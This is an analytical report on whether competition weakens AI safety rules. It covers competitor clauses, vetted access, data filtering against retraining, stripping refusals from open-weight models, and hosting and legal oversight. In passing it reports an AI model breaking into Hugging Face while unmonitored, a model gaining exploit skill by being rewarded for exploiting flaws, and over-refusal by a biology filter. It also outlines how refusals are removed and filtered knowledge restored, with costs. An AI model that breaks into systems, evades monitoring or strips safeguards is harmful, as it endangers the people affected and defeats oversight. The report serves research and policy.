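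| Developer | Date of clause | Effect of a lax rival | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on four conditions | None announced |
| Anthropic | February 2026, revised in July | Its promises to delay the most capable models may not apply | Feared situation had "not yet arisen" in July |
| Google | April 2026 version | Google may count its own release as adding little risk | Hard for outsiders to tell |

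Google's clause is the easiest to use, because it is one consideration among several and Google has no duty to disclose when it decided the outcome. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The clause also has the marginal-risk problem described earlier, in which each release adds little risk but many together add a lot.

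In late August 2026, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. The release gave OpenAI a plausible reason to use its exception, but on 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The exception might not have helped much, because GLM-5.3 was the weaker model and so did little to justify releasing Astra.

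OpenAI had already begun to tighten its rules because of its own models' behaviour. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was replacing a framework that mostly dated from December 2023. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning on its most capable models, using classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, so a rival that skipped it could do the same work with about a sixth less. OpenAI accepted that disadvantage because one of its models had broken into Hugging Face while unmonitored.

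The companies wrote the competitor clauses with rivals in mind, but no particular competitor's release seems to have forced any of the changes. Anthropic said the situation it was preparing for had not happened. Mowshowitz objects that preparing for it can itself do damage: "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A developer has less reason to hurry if it expects others to keep their commitments, so each exception makes the next one easier to justify.

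The argument for an exception to a provider's safety rules is strongest when misusers can already get the same dangerous capability from a rival's model. OpenAI and Google recognise this by requiring a real change in risk or a similarly capable rival model before they make an exception. Anthropic's promises can stop applying earlier, when a competitor is about to develop such a model.

### Erotica in ChatGPT

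OpenAI's plans for adult content come closest to a case of a strict provider following a lax one. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. According to TechSpot, xAI's Grok was already known for its "Spicy" mode and looser rules. Many smaller companies also sold sexual chatbots.

Altman gave a different reason, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, which made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without them. Money was a likely motive too. An expert on dating chatbots told O'Brien (2025, *Dating chatbot expert*) that ChatGPT's subscriptions were not earning much and that erotica would bring in quick money. The revenue motive would also be a competitive one if customers were leaving for Grok, but neither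 Altman's explanation nor the expert's depends on that.

OpenAI did not launch the feature in December as planned. In March 2026 it delayed the feature again to work on the model's intelligence and personality, but said it still believed in "treating adults like adults", as quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

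Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's adult-content option still had no launch date in September and that the existing restrictions on erotica still applied. OpenAI was developing systems to estimate users' ages, which it would need before it could offer erotica to adults only.

The scandal over sexualised images made by Grok, a less-guarded rival, broke between OpenAI's announcement and its retreat. The scandal may have made OpenAI more cautious by showing investors the risks of sexual content and so strengthening the opposition inside the company, though none of the accounts of the decision establishes this.

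xAI has moved in both directions. In July 2025 it added animated "companions" to Grok, but in January 2026 it began to restrict the image editing behind the scandal. Regulators and public anger explain that change much better than competition does, because most of its large competitors already had stricter rules.

Meta also tightened its rules on sexual conversation after Reuters published parts of an internal document in August 2025. The document allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta removed the passages and later that month said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

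### Political and violent content

Competition is easier to see in the rules on politics. Elon Musk complained in 2023 that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct", and he presented his own looser chatbot, which came later, as the alternative.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model refused fewer than 2% of questions on contested political and social topics, down from 7% for its predecessor. It also said Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers about as rarely as Grok did. The comparison with Grok is good evidence that Meta had a rival in mind, but a model that discusses abortion or immigration more readily is not necessarily more dangerous.

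xAI went further and had to retreat. In July 2025 it told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler, and xAI reversed some of the changes.

OpenAI loosened a political safeguard in April 2025. Fortune reported that critics objected that the company's revised framework made it optional to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Google still treats harmful manipulation as a severe risk in its own framework, so the leading companies have not all adopted the weaker rule.

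OpenAI has become stricter on violence for young users. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for people it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on violence, self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic content. This version also may not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls this an admission that OpenAI could remove harmful features for adults and chooses not to. Elgan is right that the limits on adults are partly a business decision, but the criticism is too sweeping, since an adult writing a crime novel has a good reason to want graphic violence.

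OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a broader rewrite of the rules for its models on 29 October 2026, organising them around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged. OpenAI put less emphasis on preventing physical harm when it described the purpose of its highest-ranking rules, a change Mowshowitz dislikes, but the new document seemed similar to the old one in practice. If competition had been quickly weakening OpenAI's rules, we would expect a full rewrite to show it.

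### How vetted access works

A provider can set different rules for different users. It first tests what its underlying model could help a malicious person do, then builds a public version with filters on the dangerous subjects. Professionals who need those subjects apply for access, and the provider checks their identity and work. If it accepts them, it lifts some of the filters on their accounts, monitors their use, and can withdraw the access.

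Anthropic offers one model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved users. In the summer of 2026, those approved users were mostly federal agencies, security firms and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic also exempts some trusted users from its filters on biological and chemical weapons.

Safeguards for trusted users differ in kind from those for the general public. Under rules that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, a public safeguard had to survive intensive attempts to break it, but for sufficiently trusted users Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring instead. Vetted users have something to lose, and their identity and employer are known, whereas the public filter has to work against strangers who may be lying.

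OpenAI offers a separate line of models for security work. Axios reported that OpenAI made one of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable in June 2026, and that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, according to the company's *Safety* page. A security company choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic will care about refusals as well as ability, so providers now have a reason to compete on how much they let approved customers do.

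Less-guarded rivals have made vetted access more urgent, though they did not create it. A defender whom Fable 5 refuses can now do the work with GLM-5.2, and Anthropic then loses the customer and can no longer see how that person uses AI. But Anthropic wrote its rule for trusted users well before open-weight models could build serious exploits, and even without rivals it would face the problem that an attacker and a defender may send the same request.

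The people left out are mostly at small companies or working as independent researchers, because checking them all takes far more staff time than checking large organisations and brings in less revenue per hour. Suppose that vetting takes five hours per applicant. A provider could check 100 large organisations in 500 hours, but 100,000 small companies and independent researchers would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working full time for a year. The hours are invented, but the difference in scale is real.

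One open-source security researcher told Axios that restrictions on the best American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate attacks. The researcher uses frontier models to study how abilities such as persuasion and finding software flaws are developing. People in this position maintain software that large companies depend on, but they may have no employer to vouch for them when a provider vets users. Vetting also can't eliminate the risk, because a criminal who steals an approved account can use the permissive version until the provider notices.

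### Pledges and shared limits

A company that fears being undercut can ask its competitors to make the same promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), agreed to publish safety frameworks. Before Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers that had published such frameworks. The list included OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but not Mistral or Z.ai.

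The Seoul pledge probably encouraged some companies to publish safety frameworks. It did not lead the developer of GLM-5.3 to publish one in time, and it did not prevent xAI, which had a framework, from releasing the tools behind the Grok scandal. These frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, so a company can follow one carefully and still be lax about sexual images.

The October 2026 CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* links to an interview about AI companies' pledge to implement safety measures. Such a pledge restrains competition to loosen safeguards only if it names the measures, includes the companies most likely to weaken theirs, and lets outsiders check compliance.

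OpenAI has proposed firmer arrangements. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026), it called for shared global standards, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. A week later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

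At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer that reached a limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, while companies under the same rule can slow down together.

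OpenAI suggests perplexity as one way to judge when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a score of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity can help compare models' abilities, but it doesn't measure whether they refuse dangerous requests. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

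Even a good agreement of this type would do little about most of the systems described in earlier sections. It concerns models more capable than today's best, while people strip safeguards from models months behind the best. It could matter later, if Chinese developers joined and agreed not to publish the weights of a model above a limit until they had shown it was safe.

Laws also bind companies that would never sign a voluntary pledge. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, which explains the timing better than any competitor's move. A stricter law could also suit a large company, because it can afford compliance staff that a small rival cannot.

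Safety can also help sell a model to businesses. A company that lets an AI assistant read its email needs the assistant to ignore hidden instructions from outsiders, and it would rather not explain to its customers why it buys from a supplier involved in a scandal. These reasons give providers more incentive to add safeguards for their customers than to refuse requests that could harm other people. A security firm may even see such refusals as a defect.

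### Is there a race to the bottom?

In a race to the bottom, each company loosens its rules because it expects to lose customers otherwise, and all of them end up worse off. The table gives one company's profit, in invented units, depending on what it and its only rival do. The rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps its rule | Rival loosens its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its rule | 10 | 6 |
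| Company loosens its rule | 13 | 8 |

The company earns more by loosening its rules whether the rival keeps its own (13 rather than 10) or loosens them (8 rather than 6). The rival has the same incentive, so both loosen and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their rules. A binding agreement would help them, which is the reasoning behind OpenAI's proposal.

If loosening also leads to lawsuits, fines, resignations or lost business customers, and these losses exceed 3 units, the company does better by keeping its rule whatever the rival does. Whether companies loosen their rules therefore depends on how much customers want looser rules and how large these losses are.

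The main changes from 2025 and 2026 do not look like a steady race.

| Date | Change | Direction | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause | Looser on paper | Expected conduct of rivals |
| October 2025 | OpenAI announces erotica for adults | Looser | Complaints about restrictions, probably revenue |
| From January 2026 | xAI restricts Grok's image editing | Stricter | Scandal and regulators |
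| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Looser on paper | Expected conduct of rivals |
| March 2026 | OpenAI shelves erotica | Kept strict | Staff, advisers and investors |
| June 2026 | OpenAI makes GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive | Looser for approved users | Unclear, possibly competition |
| August 2026 | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology filter | Looser | Over-refusal |
| August 2026 | OpenAI requires monitoring of its most capable training runs | Stricter | Its own models' break-in |
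| September 2026 | OpenAI strengthens safeguards for Astra | Stricter | Astra's hacking ability |

Rivals were the main cause of only two of these changes, both to written policies. The table probably understates their influence, because a company would rather say that it is listening to users than that it is copying a competitor. Providers also have more reason to act on complaints about refusals when users can switch to a rival. Still, several providers tightened their rules while laxer rivals were growing, which would be unexpected if competition only pushed providers to loosen them.

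Competition should put more pressure on rules about lawful erotica than on rules about weapons that could kill thousands of people, because many adults want erotica and few honest customers want help with a weapon. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that allowing erotica would attract 500,000 subscribers at $240 a year, or $120 million. Answering dangerous questions about viruses might attract 5,000, worth $1.2 million. If those answers carried a one-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that cost the company $10 billion, the expected annual loss would be $10 million, more than eight times the gain.

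Mistakes about erotica are also easier to correct. A provider that finds its adult mode is harming users can switch it off, as xAI did with parts of Grok's image editing, but it cannot undo an epidemic that its chatbot helped someone start. Providers also disagree about whether adult content is wrong at all, whereas none advertises a mainstream chatbot as willing to help with nerve gas.

OpenAI's retreat shows that providers do not always give in to this pressure. Opposition from its staff, advisers and investors outweighed the likely revenue, at least for now. A company with fewer business customers and more permissive owners might have gone ahead.

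The competitor clauses concern catastrophic risks, not erotica, so rivals seem to put pressure on those rules too. How much pressure depends on what a provider would lose by keeping the rule. A provider that refuses to explain how to make a weapon loses very few customers, so it can keep refusing even if its rivals do not. A provider that holds back an entire model because it might be dangerous could lose its place among the leaders, and Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back such models.

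Competition can also lead providers to block fewer questions on topics near a weapons rule without changing the rule itself. Fable 5's original biology filter gave many people with ordinary health questions a reason to try another chatbot, and Anthropic soon narrowed it. Narrowing a filter is an improvement if it lets through only harmless questions, but a provider under pressure to keep customers will be tempted to let through some doubtful ones too.

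## Can developers and hosting sites keep safeguards on open-weight models?

The provider of a closed model can change its filters at any time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that publishes weights must build in safeguards before release, and afterward it depends on the sites that host the model and the companies that run it. Nobody has found a way to make safeguards permanent, but developers may be able to make some dangerous knowledge harder to restore, and hosts can make models whose safeguards have been removed harder to find and use.

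### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. If the model never learned the harmful material, the attacker has to find it and train the model on it. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A developer who wants to keep a model from learning harmful material therefore has to remove it from the pretraining text.

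In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology related to weapons out of training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, software flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which included words such as "pathogen". The strictest filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler one used a classifier late in training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

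The researchers then tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about the removed subject. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess and added a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Filtering caused no measurable loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology, though O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

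Restoring the knowledge to the filtered models was also difficult. O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights), and the protection lasted more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Researchers have defeated many other defences, usually within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated, harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, so a business that adapts a filtered model to its own work probably won't undo the protection by accident.

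10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands, and argue that the main obstacle is obtaining the text to train on. Their attacks used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents as a stand-in for truly dangerous material. Producing that collection and its companion tests cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection would probably be harder to assemble.

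The cost of retraining a model deters individuals but does less to protect the public. If one group published a retrained model, redistributors could copy it, as they now copy models stripped of their safeguards.

### When the prompt supplies what is missing

Filtering also fails if the user gives the model the right document. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in each prompt. The filtered models then answered well, as did the unfiltered one. An attacker who connects a filtered model to a search tool may get the same result without knowing which paper to look for.

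O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a person could use the search tool without the model, so the model adds little. This is partly right, but a model can also explain a paper that the reader does not understand, and a novice may need that help most.

The researchers also tried a second defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. It stopped models from using the supplied text and worked well alongside filtering. No model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text.

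Filtering also works only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not general tendencies such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests. Another team filtered out toxic text, but its models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. A developer therefore can't rely on filtering to prevent harassment, scams or the encouragement of violent plans.

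Filtering training text is also poorly suited to limiting hacking ability, because much of the knowledge involved is ordinary programming. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and improved its hacking through further training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's ability to build exploits improved more than Z.ai had intended, because it earned rewards for exploiting flaws during practice. Filtering the base model's training text would probably not have prevented that.

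### Does the protection last?

Later studies have made filtering more precise, but they disagree about how hard it is to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, and discarding those documents loses too much good text. It also cites two studies in which models that had seen less of the harmful material were harder to teach to refuse correctly. Developers that filter may therefore have to put more work into refusal training.

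*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger models. Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, though larger models needed more computing power. The attackers had exactly the data the filter had removed, so the result supports the view that access to data is the main obstacle for them.

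*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) re-examined two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. It found that changing the unfiltered model's mathematical form, in a way that takes little computation, could reproduce the filtered model's apparent resistance to retraining. That resistance may therefore be weak evidence that the knowledge is missing. The paper concludes that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once testers account for this.

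If that is right, the 10,000-step result is much weaker evidence than it seemed. The filtered models still scored at chance before anyone retrained them, which matters because most people who download a model never retrain it.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes the newest method, which goes further than filtering. It trains a model on filtered text while repeatedly pushing it away from the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to undo this training as to undo filtering alone. Many attackers could still manage the extra computing, but finding that much text could be impossible if little has been written on the dangerous subject.

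For a given level of protection, the method also did less damage to other knowledge in larger models. But even the 1-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards. Glarou and Jaggi also measure success by how much retraining an attacker needs, the kind of measure that the October paper questions. Someone should run the same check on their models before developers rely on them.

Developers of open-weight models have little reason not to filter narrow, dangerous areas of biology and chemistry out of their training data, since doing so costs little. But the evidence does not show that a filtered model is safe to publish regardless of its other capabilities.

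### What Z.ai gained by waiting two weeks

A developer can also release a model in stages. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for about two weeks of testing. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only verified users would get its most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen that Z.ai was the first Chinese developer Wagner knew of to publicly give safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

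The delay let Z.ai postpone the release or publish a weaker model if the partners found something alarming. Neither is possible once people have copies. The delay also gave Z.ai time to improve the refusals that ordinary users of the published model would encounter.

Defenders gained less from the two weeks before release. According to Axios, Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Software makers could start work on fixes before attackers had the same model, but two weeks is a short time to write, test and install them. Z.ai could have helped defenders more by making the release depend on a condition, such as the repair of the worst flaws, instead of setting a date in advance.

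Most of the new protections covered only Z.ai's own service. The company acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* therefore calls the model's guardrails temporary and contrasts them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

The weights came with trained refusals, but anyone who wanted to remove them could soon do so. By mid-September, a company that sells access to models stripped of safeguards was offering a version of GLM-5.3 on its website. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's researchers removed the model's refusals that same month, and that the altered copy complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The delay was a useful precaution that other developers should copy, but it postponed the problem by only two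 weeks.

### Publishing how removable the safeguards are

Z.ai could itself have run a test like Anthropic's during those two weeks. In such a test, a developer would give testers a fixed amount of time and computing power to remove the model's refusals, then compare the altered model with the original. The comparison should cover ordinary tasks as well as harmful requests, because a model that stops refusing but can no longer write working code is less of a threat. The developer would publish the result before releasing the weights and keep the method private.

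Such a test would correct a common weakness in safety reports, including CAISI's on GLM-5.2, which describe the model as released. If testers can remove a model's refusals in an afternoon, the developer should judge the release by what the model can do without those refusals.

A test that failed to break a model's safeguards would be harder to interpret than one that succeeded, because it would show only that the testers' own methods failed within their budget. An attacker may have more time or a better idea. The October paper illustrates how a model can look resistant to one kind of attack for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. Casper and colleagues list realistic tampering tests among the field's unsolved technical problems.

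Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid the test. A company that published a poor result would invite criticism, while a rival with equally weak safeguards could avoid it by not publishing. The tests would be more useful if several developers agreed on the same budget and published their results together.

### Hugging Face's rules and its practice

Once the weights are public, much depends on the hosting site Hugging Face. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Hugging Face Content Policy* that the policy bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can delete such material and close accounts. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face can also act case by case against models outside the listed categories, although the policy does not define how it decides.

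According to ConductAtlas, the version of the policy still in force in October 2026 dates from April 2025. The tool that automated the removal of refusals came out seven months later, and the policy does not make clear whether a model with its refusals removed is allowed. Its ban on hacking content depends on what the content was designed to do. A model that refuses nothing can help with hacking, but its maker can say it was designed for other purposes.

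In practice, Hugging Face seems to act on how a model is described, and it does so inconsistently. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still had other altered models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions. A different uploader described a third version as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. That description appears to break the policy as plainly as the one Hugging Face acted on. The company did not answer questions about the difference.

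The gap between rules and practice extends beyond hacking to sexual images. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities, which violates the site's content policy. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine of the site's top image tools in July 2026 and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request.

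Hugging Face acts more firmly against software that attacks its own users. It works with a security company to scan models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. In November 2026 an outside researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models and found five that carried a hidden program for taking over the user's computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all five, but people had already downloaded them 2,428 times, and a copy of one remained on another registry. Their makers had advertised at least two as "uncensored", so people who look for models with their safeguards removed may put their own computers at risk.

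Malicious code is easier to police than missing safeguards, because a scanner can detect a hidden program without running the model. Checking whether a model refuses harmful requests means asking it questions, which would be expensive across millions of models. Hugging Face could still find most of the stripped models that are advertised as such, since outside researchers have done so with a list of search words. Uploaders would then stop using those words, but this would still help because fewer casual users would find the models by searching.

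### What Nvidia's purchase changes

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the hosting site Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The purchase is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). It still needs regulators' approval, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing.

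In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models "from every model builder". This mainly reassures developers who use rival chips or compete with Nvidia's own models. Huang mentions safety only briefly, as one of several things that Nvidia's engineers could help to improve. He does not say what will happen to models that people have altered to remove their refusals, and Nvidia could delete all of them without breaking his promise.

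The purchase makes better enforcement affordable but does not make it likely. Nvidia will have far more money than Hugging Face for moderation and more to lose from a scandal, and its filing already warns investors that governments may restrict open models. But Nvidia also sells the chips that run these models, so it profits from a large and busy site, and strict moderation could drive some of that activity elsewhere.

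### Why deleting the original is not enough

Deleting a safeguard-stripped model from Hugging Face does not remove its compressed copies under other accounts or in other companies' registries. The 10a Labs data includes about 1,800 compressed copies of models from the most-copied producer.

Acting against redistributors would have a wider effect, because three accounts, one of them since removed, made just over half of the copies. Removing the stripped models from all three accounts would have taken down about 4,200 copies, a third of all the repositories 10a Labs counted. The originals would remain, but many are too large to run on an ordinary computer until someone compresses them.

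Hugging Face could tell redistributors to stop compressing models that break its rules, without closing their accounts. Closing the accounts would hurt people who use the ordinary models that redistributors also compress. One of the three redistributors used search words to find models stripped of their safeguards, and the same words would work just as well for excluding them.

The effect might not last. Compression takes much less skill than removing refusals did before that was automated, and about a quarter of producers already redistribute models. New accounts could replace the old ones within months, although they would have to build an audience and a catalog of several thousand files.

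The registry whose default list includes one popular family of models stripped of safeguards may have more influence than any of these accounts. If it removed that family from the list, developers could still install the models manually, but some would probably use whichever ordinary model appeared first.

### Other sites and honest users

Models that one site bans tend to reappear on another. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. Users then uploaded about 5,000 of them, at most a tenth, to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They may have uploaded others to sites that nobody checked, but the deletions probably left fewer models that ordinary users could easily find.

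Chatbots stripped of their safeguards could be harder to suppress because other sites already host many of them. Banning them from Hugging Face would still matter. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from giving everybody a finished model. A ban would mostly stop casual users, who are the least likely to search for a replacement.

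The burden of restrictions would fall partly on researchers and defenders. Woodward also accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws, and Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who writes software for removing refusals, claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, considers the benefits too small to justify the risk (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Neither Weidmann nor Flick has good figures on who downloads these models, because Hugging Face does not publish any.

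Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how refusal works inside models, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". Stokel-Walker reports that Arditi wants a middle ground between models that only the developer controls and models with almost every limit removed. Researchers would look for ways to adapt a model to a user's needs while keeping some of its safeguards.

Another compromise would keep stripped models available, but only to people who apply for them. Researchers already have to apply for the collection of biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. Under a similar rule for the most capable stripped models, an honest security researcher would have to fill in a form and wait a few days. An approved user could still leak a copy, and somebody would have to pay staff to read the forms. Click-through conditions, like those on the altered GLM-5.3, are no substitute, because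 a criminal can accept them too.

### Checks by the companies that run large models

Hosting rules matter less for the largest models, because most people who download one lack the hardware to run it. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, while the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion. The memory figures below assume 4 bits per parameter and exclude the extra memory a model needs while running.

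| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Where most people could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical stripped model | 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | At home |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 160 gigabytes | On a company's server or through a provider |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | About 380 gigabytes | Through a provider or on rented machines |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | Through a provider or on rented machines |

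An inference provider can restore some of the control that a developer gives up. It can refuse to run models whose safeguards have been removed. If it does run them, it can check who its customers are, filter the most dangerous requests, and keep records that would help police after an attack. These measures would apply to the open-weight models best able to break into a network, and would not affect people who run small models at home.

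The company selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 stripped of its safeguards gives customers control over the model without much oversight. Customers can set their own restrictions and audit how their staff use the model, but the company's website advertises that it keeps no data by default. The audit tools help an honest business supervise its employees, but they don't stop a customer who is the attacker. If police investigated such a customer, the company might have no conversations to give them.

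Identity checks would be the most valuable addition. A provider could let anonymous customers use ordinary models, and ask for proof of identity and a stated purpose only from those who want a large model without refusals. Far fewer customers want that, so the checks would take much less staff time than vetting every user. An attacker who has to steal or fake an identity faces more work and risk than one who only needs a payment card.

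Providers have a commercial reason to leave the checks out. Several sell the same open-weight models, often at similar prices, and customers can switch easily. A company that asks for a passport will lose some honest customers, as well as dishonest ones, to a company that doesn't. Privacy technology can also prevent a provider from reading prompts, so that the provider can check who its customers are but not what they are doing.

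An attacker can avoid inference providers by renting bare machines and loading the weights onto them. The company that owns the machines would not normally know which model was running, and the rental would not look unusual, because thousands of legitimate businesses also rent eight powerful chips. The company could still verify the renter's identity, which would give investigators a name to start from that they would not have if the model ran on privately owned hardware.

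## What do governments require, and what could law change?

A law can control a chatbot only by binding a person or a company. Up to five parties are involved between a model's first release and its misuse: the developer, whoever alters the model, the site that hosts it, the inference provider that runs it, and the user. As of December 2026, most of the law on safeguards applies to the developer, and criminal law applies to the user. The other parties do much of the spreading of models whose safeguards have been removed, but they have few duties specific to AI.

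### What developers owe in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, even as a free download from abroad. The European Commission's *General FAQ* roughly defines a general-purpose model as one that was trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language, or images or video from text.

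Developers of these models must keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, and appoint a representative if they are based outside the EU. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from all three duties. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a model must have published weights and a licence that lets people use, change and distribute the model without monetisation. Kimi K3 probably does not qualify, because Moonshot requires large resellers to sign a separate agreement.

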